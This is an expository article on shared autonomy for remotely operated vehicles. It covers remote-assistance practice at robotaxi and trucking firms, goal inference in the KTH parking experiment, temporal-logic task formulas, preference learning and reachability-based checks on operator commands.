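# Shared autonomy with goal inference for remotely operated vehicles

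## Operating a vehicle from a distance

In remote operation, a person outside the vehicle steers it, gives it instructions or helps its software past a difficulty. The earliest road system described in *Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* (Majstorović, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) dates from 1997 and had a joystick, a camera and ultrasound sensors. Part of its attraction was that the driver could stay safe while the vehicle went somewhere dangerous. Companies now mostly want remote operation as a fallback for situations that an automated vehicle's software cannot handle.

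In shared autonomy, a person's input and an automated controller together determine what the machine does. The controller may only block dangerous commands, or it may also estimate the remote operator's goal, such as parking in a particular bay, and help achieve it. No sensor measures the goal, so the controller maintains a belief, which assigns a probability to each goal the operator might have, and revises it as the operator steers.

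### The loop from camera to wheels

In the simplest form of remote driving, cameras on the vehicle film the road and send the images over a mobile network to a desk. The operator watches them on a screen and uses a steering wheel and pedals. The desk sends the steering angle and pedal positions back over the network, the vehicle's actuators apply them, and the operator sees the result in the next images. A driver in the seat goes through the same loop but sees the road directly.

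Distance delays both the video and the operator's commands. The picture is already old when it reaches the screen, and the vehicle has moved further by the time a command arrives. At 50 km/h, a car covers about four metres in 300 milliseconds. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report on the US industry by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research indicating that a delay of this length can make remote driving dangerous. The network can also drop out.

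A remote operator also perceives only what the sensors show, and cannot feel the car brake or glance over a shoulder. Majstorović and colleagues list delay and this reduced awareness as the main difficulties of direct control. Researchers have tried to ease both with head-mounted displays and with screens that show where the vehicle and surrounding traffic are predicted to be.

### From steering to answering questions

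Another remedy is to ask less of the operator. Bogdoll, Orf and colleagues (2021), in *Taxonomy and Survey on Remote Human Input Systems for Driving Automation Systems*, set out the dividing line drawn by SAE International, the engineering body behind the familiar levels 0 to 5 of driving automation. A remote driver performs some or all of the driving in real time, which includes watching for objects and planning manoeuvres as well as steering and braking. A remote assistant supplies information when the automated system meets something it cannot manage, and the system itself goes on driving throughout. Majstorović and colleagues sort six techniques into these two classes:

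| Technique | Class | What the operator sends | What the vehicle does with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct control | Remote driving | Steering angle, throttle, brake | Carries it out |
| Shared control | Remote driving | The same | Checks it against nearby hazards and overrides it if necessary |
| Trajectory guidance | Remote driving | A path with a speed for each part of it | Follows it |
| Waypoint guidance | Remote assistance | Points clicked on a map or camera image | Plans its own motion close to them |
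| Interactive path planning | Remote assistance | A choice among paths that the vehicle has computed | Refines the chosen path and follows it |
| Perception modification | Remote assistance | An outline around an object, marked as free space or obstacle | Corrects its map and drives on |

Further down the table, the operator's timing matters less and more of the vehicle's own software has to work. Direct control needs no automated driving as long as the link holds. Shared control needs working perception, because the controller must know where the obstacles are. With waypoint guidance, the vehicle makes the final decision about its motion, which helps with delay but can make progress slow and stop-and-go. In an early version of trajectory guidance, which falls between these, the operator adds path segments of several metres at a time, and the vehicle stops at the end of the last segment if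 no new one has arrived.

Goal inference has most to offer in shared control. The operator keeps the wheel and pedals, and the vehicle's controller carries out the commands it classifies as safe and overrides those that would end in a collision or take the vehicle off the road. Designers choose how firmly it overrides. In work that the survey describes, Anderson and colleagues continuously scored the risk of the operator's steering and gave the automation more authority as the risk rose. They tested this with people driving a real test vehicle, whereas four of the six shared-control systems in the survey had been tested only in simulation as of 2022. All six systems deal with hazards or with the balance of authority between person and machine, and none, as the survey describes them, estimates where the operator wants to end up.

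### Robotaxis and trucks in 2026

Commercial operators in the United States mostly work from the lower half of the table. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had 4,488 driverless vehicles at the end of November 2026, the number it recalled over two software faults (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Earlier that month, it had 13 operating areas across the country (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

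In February, when the fleet had about 3,000 cars, Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported roughly 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time, or one for every 43 cars. At that ratio, the agents cannot be steering the cars, and they do not watch particular cars either. When a car meets something ambiguous, it sends a request, and a free agent responds and then returns to the pool. The requests are often multiple-choice questions, according to a company statement quoted in The Autopian's *A lot of the reactions to Waymo AVs using human intervention*. Agents can also mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane and, in the most complex cases, propose a path (Waymo, 2024).

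Seven other companies described their practice in letters sent in February and March 2026 to Edward Markey, a US senator who had asked how they use remote staff. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, wrote that its specialists can offer information or advice but cannot drive a truck remotely. If nobody responds to a truck's request, the truck is meant to carry out a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as leaving the freeway. May Mobility wrote that its staff approve or suggest driving choices, which the onboard system can then reject, adjust or delay. A Motional car in difficulty stops and sends its remote centre a description of the scene and a proposed plan. The remote agent can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two consecutive lane changes to get round a blocked pick-up area. Nuro and Zoox describe much the same division of work.

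Tesla's letter is the exception. The company's operators may take direct control of a robotaxi as a last resort, but only when the car is stationary or barely moving, and the software caps their speed at 10 mph. Tesla says this lets a car in a bad position move promptly, without waiting for a first responder or a field worker. Waymo faced that problem in March, when a police officer had to get into one of its cars and drive it out of the way in the confusion around a shooting, as Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reported. A specially trained Waymo agent can prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February the company had never used this tool outside training.

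Direct control seems to be more common outside the United States. Changing Lanes, a transport newsletter, reports that the Chinese robotaxi companies Baidu Apollo Go and WeRide employ operators who can drive the cars.

Trucking is following the robotaxi pattern on a smaller scale. Guthrie reported in August that Bot Auto would support its trucks with remote assistants in the United States (*Bot Auto to use U.S.-based remote assistants for its autonomous trucking operations*, 2026). The manufacturer Roush aims to reach a production rate of 1,000 Aurora-equipped trucks a year by the end of 2026, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026).

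### Order or advice?

All seven companies told Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous guidance from a remote operator. This is believable for suggested paths, because the vehicle can compare them with what its sensors detect. Waymo's letter cites a video in which a car delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it, then took the route once the road had cleared.

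When a vehicle asks a remote agent a question of fact, it has less to check the answer against. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, Texas, an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was loading pupils with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent a remote agent in Michigan the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt. This account comes from the preliminary findings in the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

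The car had acted correctly before it sent the question. Presumably its own perception had not settled the matter, in which case it had little basis for overruling a wrong answer. Bogdoll and colleagues had already noticed that such questions fit poorly into the SAE scheme, which gives classifying an object as an example of remote assistance but also counts recognising objects as part of the driving that the vehicle is supposed to do itself.

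The safety researcher Phil Koopman goes further in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, arguing that Waymo's assistants are drivers "in a very real sense", though not full teleoperators. The Austin case partly supports him, because a person's judgement settled what the car did even though the software had control. Outsiders cannot easily tell how often this happens. Waymo states in its letter that its system resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent has answered, but all seven companies declined to disclose how often their remote staff intervene. In March 2026 the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey announced that he would introduce a bill with reporting requirements and standards for delay and operator qualifications.

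### Why infer a goal instead of asking for it

A robotaxi that has stopped in front of an obstacle has time to request help. Waymo says the average wait for an answer is "a matter of seconds", and the car continues to manage its own safety in the meantime. Waiting is harder when an operator is already steering. In *Reachability-based Human-in-the-Loop Control with Uncertain Specifications*, Gao, Jiang and colleagues had a remote operator park a small car in 2020 at KTH, the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm. The car's controller works in steps of 0.2 seconds, so a question that took three seconds to answer would span 15 commands. In the trial, one of the two free bays was no longer reachable after 4.6 seconds.

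The operator's eyes and hands are already busy, so stating a goal would take extra effort. The controller can instead infer the goal from the steering, since a turn towards one bay is some evidence that the operator wants that bay. A stated goal can also go out of date. If the operator announces the narrow bay and then changes their mind, the assistance keeps steering towards the narrow bay until they remember to tell the controller.

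Asking the operator for the goal can still be a good idea, because an answer is less ambiguous than a few degrees of steering. If the operator can tap a bay on a screen before setting off and is unlikely to change plan, inference adds little. Whether to ask or infer depends on how much a question would disrupt the task and how much harm a wrong guess would do. A controller that only prevents collisions usually doesn't need to know the goal. The exception is when it has to replace a bad command and there is more than one safe replacement, because the replacements may lead to different bays.

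### The KTH parking example

The car park in the KTH experiment has two free bays, a narrow one (P1) and a broad one (P2). Four obstacles, O1 to O4, restrict the routes. To complete the task for P1, the car must stay inside the car park, never touch an obstacle, eventually enter P1 and remain there, and eventually reach a target area (T1). The task for P2 is the same, with target area T2. The controller has both tasks from the start but no information about which one the operator prefers, and that preference may change along the way.

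Gao and colleagues used a small robotic car from a KTH research platform called SVEA. A 4G modem sends video from the car's fish-eye camera to the operator, who uses a Logitech steering wheel and pedals. The operator's commands return over the same connection. The bays and obstacles have fixed coordinates in the laboratory's motion-capture system, so the controller does not have to recognise obstacles in camera images, as it would on a street.

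The mathematical model of the car is also simple. It treats the car as a point on a plane and each command as a velocity of up to 0.3 metres per second along each axis, or about six centimetres per step. It allows for an unknown disturbance of up to one centimetre along each axis in every step. It leaves out heading and turning circle, although they matter a good deal when a real car enters a narrow bay.

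At time step $k$, the system measures the car's state, $x_k$, here its two position coordinates. The operator perceives the state through the video as $x_k^H$ ($H$ for "human"), which may differ from the measured value, and then gives a command, $u_k^H$. A verification system that Gao and colleagues call the guiding controller receives this command and produces the one the car executes, $u_k$.

One module of the guiding controller computes a safe control set for each bay. The set contains the currently available commands that keep the bay's task achievable and its safety conditions satisfied. If the operator's command lies in the set for P1, P2 or both, the car executes it unchanged ($u_k = u_k^H$).

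A second module maintains the belief, $b_k$. With two bays, $b_k$ is a pair of probabilities that start out equal, $b_k(1)$ for the task that ends in P1 and $b_k(2)$ for the one that ends in P2. A command that fits only one of the safe control sets counts as evidence for the corresponding bay.

The third module corrects the operator's command only when it fits neither set. It picks a substitute from one of the sets, weighing how much each candidate differs from the operator's command against how probable the corresponding bay is. It may therefore choose a small change towards an unlikely bay over a larger change towards a likely one. Gao and colleagues also prove that, if both tasks are achievable at the start, at least one remains achievable whatever the operator does.

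In the experiment, the guiding controller was part of the operator's station, so even corrected commands had to cross the 4G link before the car could act on them.

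## Goals, tasks and preferences: what the controller infers

Papers on shared autonomy use "intent" and "preference" for at least four different things. If the operator in the KTH car park turns the wheel left, the command is the turn, which the controller can measure. The goal is the outcome the turn is meant to achieve, such as parking in P1. The task is the goal plus any conditions on it, such as never touching an obstacle on the way. The operator may also have preferences about trade-offs, such as favouring a slow approach that stays well clear of the obstacles over a short, fast one.

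Commands, goals, task conditions and preferred trade-offs differ in how long they last and what evidence reveals them. A new command arrives several times a second. A goal usually lasts for a whole manoeuvre, so many commands provide evidence of it. Task conditions are mostly the same for every operator, and designers can write them down beforehand. An operator's preferred trade-offs may persist from one drive to the next, but a single drive provides little evidence of them. For example, an operator who approaches a bay slowly may be cautious or may just have a poor video image.

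### One action, several possible goals

Robot arms illustrate the difference between a command and a goal. An operator who makes an arm pick up an apple may want to put it in a basket or hand it to somebody. In *I See What You Want*, Jia, Qu and colleagues (2026) call the immediate act the ongoing action and the goal behind it the mission. They trained a vision-language model, which takes in images and text, to describe both from a few camera frames and a list of the actions already completed. They scored each description separately against a reference label, on a scale where a description identical to its label scores 1.

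Without special training, GPT-4o scored 0.563 for actions and 0.470 for missions, so it was worse at working out what an action was for. The newer GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.581 and 0.554. The specially trained model scored 0.825 and 0.821, almost closing the gap between actions and missions. However, an AI model had drafted the mission labels by judging how an action would naturally continue, and people checked only about half of the recordings. The high scores therefore show that the trained model can predict what people usually do next, which is less helpful when an operator has an unusual plan. In trials with a real arm, Jia and colleagues had the operator approve the predicted mission before the arm took over.

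An operator driving along the aisle of the KTH car park could be heading for either bay, so a controller could predict the operator's next command perfectly and still be wrong about which one.

### The parking task as a formula

Gao and colleagues write each parking task in linear temporal logic, a formal language for requirements over time. A formula is built from statements that are true or false at a single moment, such as "the car is in P1". In the KTH design, each statement corresponds to a straight-edged region of the floor. Words such as "not" and "and" combine the statements, and temporal operators specify when they must hold.

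With the basic temporal operator "until", "A until B" means that B becomes true at some step and A is true at every step before then. The parking task needs two operators that can be defined from "until". "Eventually B" ($\Diamond B$) means "true until B", because "true" holds at every step. "Always A" ($\Box A$) means that "not A" never happens, or in symbols $\Box A = \neg\Diamond\neg A$.

With the names of the regions written out, the task for P1 is:

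$$\varphi_1 = \Box\,\text{lot} \;\wedge\; \Box(\neg O_1 \wedge \neg O_2 \wedge \neg O_3 \wedge \neg O_4) \;\wedge\; \Diamond\Box P_1 \;\wedge\; \Diamond T_1$$

| Part | New symbols | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| $\Box\,\text{lot}$ | $\Box$ "always" | At every step, the car is in the car park |
| $\Box(\neg O_1 \wedge \neg O_2 \wedge \neg O_3 \wedge \neg O_4)$ | $\neg$ "not", $\wedge$ "and" | At every step, the car is outside all four obstacles |
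| $\Diamond\Box P_1$ | $\Diamond$ "eventually" | From some step onwards, the car is in P1 at every step |
| $\Diamond T_1$ | None | At some step, the car is in the target area T1 |

The $\wedge$ signs mean that a drive has to satisfy every part of the formula. Parking is written $\Diamond\Box P_1$ ("eventually always"), which requires the car to reach P1 and stay there. Reversing the operators gives $\Box\Diamond P_1$ ("always eventually"), which would let the car leave any number of times, provided that it always came back. A car that drove into P1 and straight out again would satisfy $\Diamond P_1$.

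The formula has no deadline, so a car that circled for an hour before parking would satisfy it. It also doesn't constrain speed or comfort, or require the car to enter P1 before it reaches T1. Gao and colleagues add that order in their calculations, where they look for ways to reach T1 from within P1.

The formula for P2, $\varphi_2$, differs only in the names of the bay and the target area. Gao and colleagues fix both formulas before the drive begins, so steering cannot change them or add a third. The fixed list matters because an operator whose goal is missing from it may be better off without help, as *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025) found with a robot arm.

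A person may also rank whole tasks, for instance preferring P1 but accepting P2. Researchers have begun to learn such rankings from pairwise comparisons, as in *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025).

### Why the controller does not infer the safety rules

The first two parts of the formula are the same for both bays, so the controller keeps the car in the car park and away from the obstacles whatever goal it infers.

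If the controller also inferred these conditions, it could mistake an operator's errors for preferences. An operator who misjudges a distance on the fish-eye video may steer towards O2. The controller could treat this as a mistake, or as evidence that the operator doesn't mind hitting O2. The more often the operator made the mistake, the stronger that evidence would look, so the controller would weaken its protection for the operators who need it most.

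Learning the rules from good examples has a different weakness, because a method trained only on lawful drives may still rank unlawful ones higher. Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues (2023), in *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles*, trained two standard preference-learning methods on one participant's choices within 50 pairs of simulated drives up to a stop sign. All of these drives obeyed the traffic rule. The researchers then tested the methods on 100 new pairs, each with one drive that obeyed the rule and one that broke it. The two methods ranked the lawful drive higher in only 40% and 31% of the pairs, both worse than chance.

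When the researchers added 50 mixed pairs to the training data, the figures rose to 87% and 100%. The test covered only one person and one junction, but the cause of the failure is general, because examples of lawful driving don't show a learner how bad the alternative is. Examples of dangerous driving are hard to collect on real roads, and simulated ones may be unrealistic. Even a score of 100% on a test set doesn't guarantee the right choice for the next pair.

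People also sometimes want things that the rules forbid. Karagulle and colleagues mention the rolling stop, in which a driver slows at a stop sign without halting. Their method cannot learn to prefer a rolling stop to a full one, however often a person chooses it. It ignores those choices and fits as many of the others as it can.

However, a fixed rule may be wrong for the situation. Remote operators often get involved because something unusual has happened, such as a lorry breaking down where a car can only pass it by crossing a solid line. If the designers made "never cross a solid line" an absolute condition, the controller will block a sensible manoeuvre. It therefore seems wise to keep the list of absolute conditions short and to treat less important rules as ones the operator may trade off.

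### Learning how someone likes a car to drive

In linear temporal logic, a drive either meets a requirement or doesn't, so the logic cannot distinguish a gentle drive into P1 from a jerky one. Signal temporal logic adds time limits, such as "eventually, within ten seconds", and a number called robustness, which measures the margin by which a drive meets or misses a requirement. If a car must always stay at least two metres from a pedestrian and never gets closer than five, its robustness is 3. If it gets as close as one metre, its robustness is −1. For "always", robustness is the lowest value at any moment of the drive, and for requirements joined by "and", it is the lowest value among them.

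To represent personal preferences, weighted signal temporal logic multiplies these margins by positive weights. For a drive $s$ and two requirements $\varphi_a$ and $\varphi_b$, the weighted robustness $r$ is

$$r(s, \varphi_a \wedge \varphi_b) = \min\big(w_a\, r(s,\varphi_a),\; w_b\, r(s,\varphi_b)\big)$$

The following invented example has one requirement about distance and one about comfort:

| Drive | Distance margin | Comfort margin | Score with weights 1 and 3 | Score with weights 3 and 1 |
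|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| C (too close) | −1 | 5 | −1 | −3 |

The weights decide whether A or B comes first. The requirement with the smaller weight counts for more, because the lowest weighted value determines the score. Drive C comes last in both columns and would do so with any positive weights, because a negative value stays negative when multiplied by a positive weight, which is how the method keeps preferences from overriding safety.

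Few people could state their own weights, so a controller has to learn them. In 2024, Karagulle, Ozay and colleagues, in *Incorporating Logic in Online Preference Learning for Safe Personalization of Autonomous Vehicles*, did this by asking people to choose between pairs of drives. Their method starts with a large random sample of possible weights, all equally probable. It assumes that a person with given weights usually picks the drive with the higher score but sometimes doesn't, especially when the scores are close. The probability of choosing drive $i$ over drive $j$ is

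$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}}$$

where $r_i$ and $r_j$ are the two scores. After each answer, Bayes' rule makes the weights that predicted it more probable and the others less so. The method then picks the question whose answer it expects to be most informative. In tests with simulated people, it needed a median of 10 questions to settle on an answer, compared with about 25 when it chose questions at random. The researchers had reason to want a short questionnaire, since the 50 pairs in the 2023 study could overwhelm participants.

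The main study had 11 participants and two scenarios, a junction with a pedestrian crossing and an overtaking manoeuvre on a highway. Professional racing drivers had recorded 17 drives for each scenario, following loose instructions such as "aggressive" or "cautious" but obeying the rules in every drive. Participants watched replays from the driver's seat of a simulator. They answered up to 12 questions per scenario, followed by three validation questions that the method did not learn from. The researchers discarded one participant's overtaking data, which left 21 cases.

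The learned weights agreed with 94% of the training answers and 79% of the validation answers. Guessing would have scored 50%. The validation figure is more informative because the method had chosen the weights to fit the training answers. However, all three validation questions compared the drive that the method ranked highest with another drive, and in one of them the other drive was the one ranked lowest. The 79% therefore shows that people tended to like the top-ranked drive, but is weaker evidence that the rest of the ranking was right.

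Low confidence was a fairly good sign that the method had failed. In four cases, it never reached the required 99% confidence in a set of weights, and in three of these it got no more than one validation answer right. Only one of the confident cases scored that low. When Karagulle and colleagues counted only the confident cases, agreement rose to 86%. A controller could therefore fall back on a standard driving style whenever its confidence is low.

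The participants judged the drives as occupants and did not steer, so the results do not show that a controller can learn such preferences from a remote operator's commands. Surveys cited in the 2024 paper also indicate that people often want an automated car to drive differently from how they drive themselves, so copying an operator's steering style might produce assistance that the operator dislikes. A questionnaire before the first shift would avoid this problem, and each scenario in the study took less than 20 minutes.

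Earlier methods searched for weights by random sampling or gradual adjustment and could miss the best ones. In *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025) reformulated the search so that a solver can find weights that agree with as many comparisons as possible. They also extended the method to rankings and demonstrations, and tried it on simulated robot navigation and Formula 1 race data.

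*Expressive Power of WSTL Formulas for Learning to Rank* (Karagulle, Cardona and colleagues, 2026) shows that a formula doesn't always have weights that reproduce a given ranking. In one example with two requirements and four trajectories, all of them safe, the weights could produce only 7 of the 24 possible rankings. Replacing the formula with "the formula or the formula", which is logically equivalent but has more places for weights, made all 24 possible. If a learned model fits a person's answers badly, the answers may still be consistent, and the problem may be the formula's structure.

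### Which vehicle an operator would choose

An operator who looks after several vehicles also has preferences about which one to help first. In *Scaled Autonomy*, Swamy, Reddy and colleagues (2019) tried to learn these preferences from small fleets and apply them to larger ones. Someone watching four robots can keep track of them all and take over the one that needs it most, but this is much harder with twelve. The researchers recorded which of four robots people chose and trained a model to score each robot according to its situation. With twelve robots, the system then automatically switched the person to the one with the highest score.

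The model treats each choice as a comparison. If an operator helps robot 3, the model infers that robot 3 was more urgent than the others at that moment, but not whether the others were fine. A simpler model, which sorted situations by whether the operator stepped in, lost the comparison between robots. In simulation, the comparison-based model identified the true first choice among twelve robots 79% of the time, compared with 32% for the simpler model.

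In a study where 12 people did a navigation task in a video game, the teams of person and robots performed significantly better with automatic switching than when people chose for themselves. One participant's learned model favoured robots near the finish and another's favoured robots near health packs. In both cases, the robots trained by that participant tended to fail in those places. The evidence from real machines is much more limited, and comes from one of the researchers controlling up to three small robots.

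Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose a different approach to a similar problem in *FleetAgent*, a system for fleets of driverless cars. Each car sends a compact description of the road, nearby objects and its own planned path to a language model in the cloud. The model explains the situation in words and rates the need for intervention from 0 to 10. A plan that is safe and efficient should score 0, a safe but inefficient one 5, and one with an immediate safety problem 10. Another AI model drafted the ratings used for training, and people checked and corrected them.

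FleetAgent learns to apply a fixed scale rather than infer any operator's preferences, so two operators with different habits would get the same ratings for the same cars. This is probably safer, because a car that is about to hit something should come first whoever is on duty. A system trained on one person's choices, like the 2019 one, would also learn to overlook what that person overlooks.

The model's ratings failed in 12.12% of the test cases. Peng and colleagues count a rating as a failure if it is lower than the human-checked rating or exceeds it by more than two points. The best general-purpose model they compared it with, GPT-4o working from a text description, failed in 13.63%. They tested the models on recorded data, so it is still unknown whether the ratings would help operators at work.

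### Three awkward cases

When an operator stops in the aisle, the command is clear but could serve almost any goal. The operator may be comparing the two bays, waiting for a frozen picture to recover or giving up. A stop of any finite length is compatible with both task formulas, because "eventually" has no deadline. If this operator often pauses before a tight manoeuvre, the stop may reveal something about trade-offs, but a sensible controller would leave its belief about the goal roughly unchanged. It would also need a separate way to recognise that the operator has given up, since abandoning the attempt is not one of the two tasks.

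When an operator drives past P1 in order to reverse into it, the commands point away from the goal. A controller that judges by direction will infer that the goal is P2. In the KTH trial, the belief in P2 rose as the car passed P1, which was correct because the operator was going to P2. If the operator had planned to reverse into P1, the inference would have been wrong, but only temporarily if later commands could correct it.

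The KTH controller can also make a mistake that it cannot undo, because it never restores a task it has classified as infeasible. Partway through the trial, it classified the task for P1 as infeasible, even though the formula allows a car to pass a bay and come back, and the model of the car lets it reverse. If the operator had then started to reverse, the controller might still have let the car into P1 as a detour on the way to P2, but it could no longer have corrected a bad command in favour of P1.

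The choice of model also limits what a controller can infer. Some drivers always reverse into a parking bay because it makes leaving easier. The KTH model leaves out the car's heading, so it represents parking forwards and parking backwards the same way. A controller would need a model that includes heading to learn this preference, or even to express it in a formula.

If an operator is happy with either bay, the task is "$\varphi_1$ or $\varphi_2$", which is easy to write in linear temporal logic but isn't on the KTH list. The belief can only divide its probability between the two bays. An even split is the most natural way to represent this operator, but it would also appear if the controller could not tell which bay the operator wanted. Gao and colleagues mix these two meanings, since they define the belief as a probability distribution but also describe each entry as measuring the operator's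 preference for that task.

If the operator wants a particular bay but the controller hasn't identified which one, it should try to keep both within reach, but it can head straight for the broad bay if the operator has no preference. Adding "either bay" as a third possible goal would distinguish these cases in principle. In practice, the operator's steering might never reveal the difference, because someone without a preference still has to drive towards one bay or the other. The controller would get more information here by asking the operator before setting off than by observing the whole drive.

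## The commands a vehicle can safely accept

A command can be a mistake even if it does no immediate harm. A car heading for a wall at speed, for example, may already be too close to stop. To catch such commands in time, Gao and colleagues calculate backwards from the parking bay to find every position from which the car is guaranteed to be able to reach it. Their controller accepts a command only if the car will still be in one of these positions one step later.

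### One step from a wall

The calculation needs a model of how far the car can move in one step. Gao and colleagues give only the general form, but the natural reading of their description is

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + 0.2\,u_k + w_k$$

Each step lasts 0.2 seconds. Along each axis, the velocity $u_k$ is at most 0.3 m/s and the disturbance $w_k$ at most 0.01 m.

Suppose that the car is 3 cm from a wall and the operator drives towards it at speed $v$. In one step the car moves $0.2v$ metres, and in the worst case the disturbance pushes it one centimetre further. To stay out of the wall, it needs

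$$0.03 - 0.2v - 0.01 \ge 0, \quad\text{so}\quad v \le \frac{0.03 - 0.01}{0.2} = 0.1 \text{ m/s}$$

The controller can therefore accept 0.1 m/s but not 0.2 m/s. The same sum gives the limit at other distances:

| Distance from the wall | Highest safe speed towards it |
|---|---|
| 7 cm or more | 0.3 m/s, the car's maximum |
| 5 cm | 0.2 m/s |
| 3 cm | 0.1 m/s |
| 1 cm | 0 |
| Touching | The car must move away at 0.05 m/s or more |

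Because the controller always allows for the worst disturbance, it blocks some commands that would have turned out fine.

In Gao and colleagues' model, the input is the car's velocity, so the car can switch from full speed forwards to full speed backwards between one step and the next. They misleadingly call this model a double integrator. In a double integrator, the input is an acceleration and the state includes the velocity, so a moving car needs time to stop.

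### Working backwards from the bay

For any target set $X$, the positions one step away from it are

$$BR(X) = \{x : \text{some } u \in U \text{ gives } f(x,u,w) \in X \text{ for every } w \in W\}$$

where $U$ contains the commands the car can carry out, $W$ contains the possible disturbances, and $f$ is the model's prediction of the next position. The order of "some" and "every" matters. The controller has to choose a command before the disturbance happens, so one command must work against all of them.

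Repeating this step gives the reachable set, the states from which the car can reach the target despite bounded disturbances. If the car must also stay within an allowed region $\Omega$ on the way, the calculation is

$$R_0 = X, \qquad R_N = BR(R_{N-1}) \cap \Omega$$

and the reachable set combines $R_0$, $R_1$, $R_2$ and so on. In the parking example, $\Omega$ is the car park without the four obstacles.

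Along one axis, the car can move six centimetres in a step, and the disturbance can push it back by one. Each round of the calculation therefore adds a band five centimetres wide around the bay, wherever there are no obstacles in the way. A car with a clear path to a bay one metre away is in the twentieth band, so it can get there in 20 steps, or four seconds, even under the worst disturbance.

The car must also be able to stay in the bay once it arrives. This requires an invariant set, a set of states that some choice of inputs can keep the car inside for ever, despite bounded disturbances. To find the largest one in P1, the calculation starts with the whole bay and deletes every position from which no command is sure to keep the car inside. Each deletion shrinks the set, which may rule out further positions, so the calculation repeats until nothing changes:

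$$Q_0 = P_1, \qquad Q_{j+1} = BR(Q_j) \cap Q_j$$

With the KTH bounds, this deletes nothing from any rectangular bay at least two centimetres wide, because the car can always aim for a point at least one centimetre from every edge. A real car wouldn't fit in a two-centimetre bay, but the model treats the car as a point, so designers first have to shrink the free areas to account for the car's size.

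### From the parking formula to a set of commands

*Temporal logic trees* extend this calculation to whole formulas. *Temporal Logic Trees for Model Checking and Control Synthesis* (Gao, Abate and colleagues, 2020) sets out the general method. The tree alternates between sets of states and operators from the formula, with the regions named in the formula at the bottom. "Eventually" and "until" each add a reachable set above them, and "always" adds an invariant set. "Or" takes the union of two sets, and "and" takes their intersection. The set at the top, or root, should contain the states from which the vehicle can complete the whole task.

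The tree for parking in P1 has a single branch with three sets:

| Set | How to build it | What it means for the car |
|---|---|---|
| $X_2$ | The target area T1 | The task is complete |
| $X_1$ | Reachable set of $X_2$, staying within the largest invariant set in P1 | The car is in the bay and can reach T1 without leaving |
| $X_0$ | Reachable set of $X_1$, staying within the free part of the car park | The car can get to the bay |

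For each task, the controller keeps a counter that records which of these sets the car has got to. The safe control set for task $i$ at step $k$ is then

$$U_{i,k} = \{u \in U : f(x_k, u, w) \in X_\ell \text{ for every } w \in W\}$$

where $X_\ell$ is the set that the counter points to. While the car is on its way, any command that keeps it in $X_0$ is safe for P1, even if it makes the car stop or drive away from the bay. Once the car is in $X_1$, only commands that keep it there are safe for P1. The operator can still drive out again if the command is in the safe control set for P2.

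The algorithm ends when the car reaches T1 or T2, so something else, such as a parking brake, has to keep the car there.

Many earlier methods turn the formula into an automaton, a kind of flow chart, and divide the vehicle's possible states into cells, whose number grows exponentially with the number of state variables. These methods also usually produce a single control policy, which is of little use to an operator who wants to steer. A temporal logic tree does not need cells, and it produces a set of acceptable commands the operator can choose from.

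### Cars that need room to stop

The small KTH car can accelerate or brake at up to 1.5 metres per second squared, according to a follow-up study by the same group. It therefore needs at least three centimetres to stop from 0.3 m/s. The simple model allows that speed seven centimetres from a wall. One step later, the car may be touching the wall and still moving at full speed, so the model can allow a command that causes a collision.

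The 2020 follow-up by Jiang, Gao and colleagues, *Ensuring safety for vehicle parking tasks using Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis*, used a more realistic model. Its state consists of two position coordinates, the heading and the speed. Its inputs are acceleration and a steering angle of up to 36 degrees either way. A car in this model cannot slide sideways and turns only while moving, so whether it can enter a bay depends partly on its heading and speed.

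The sets now have curved boundaries in four dimensions. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability represents such a set by giving each state $x$ a number, $V(x)$. The number is zero or more if the car can reach the target despite the worst disturbance, and negative otherwise. The calculation starts at the target and works backwards in time. At every state, it assumes that the controller picks the input that raises $V$ fastest while the disturbance does as much as it can to lower it:

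$$\max_{u}\,\min_{w}\; \nabla V(x) \cdot f(x,u,w)$$

In this expression, $\nabla V$ is the slope of $V$, and $f$ is now the rate at which the state changes. With the finished $V$, the controller can test any command by checking that the number will still not be negative a short time $h$ later:

$$V(x) + h \min_{w} \nabla V(x) \cdot f(x,u,w) \ge 0$$

(Jiang, Gao and colleagues print a minus sign where this formula has a plus, apparently by mistake.) For the simple car, $V$ can be the distance to the wall. With $h = 0.2$ seconds, the test then gives the same limit of 0.1 m/s at three centimetres.

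Jiang, Gao and colleagues calculated the sets before the drive and loaded them onto the car's computer, which then only had to test commands. In one demonstration, the car parked itself. In another, a remote operator drove it to just short of the bay and then switched on the automatic controller for the final manoeuvre. In a simulation that began with every bay full, the car waited in the car park until two bays became free after seven seconds, then drove to the one it could reach sooner. The researchers report no success rates for the demonstrations or the simulation.

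### Requirements that work separately but not together

Suppose a broken-down lorry blocks the only road to a depot. A car on that road could reach the depot if the lorry were not there, and it could avoid the lorry by stopping. The car's position therefore belongs to both the set for "eventually reach the depot" and the set for "always avoid the lorry", but no drive satisfies both requirements. A tree that calculates the two sets separately and then intersects them will wrongly include this position.

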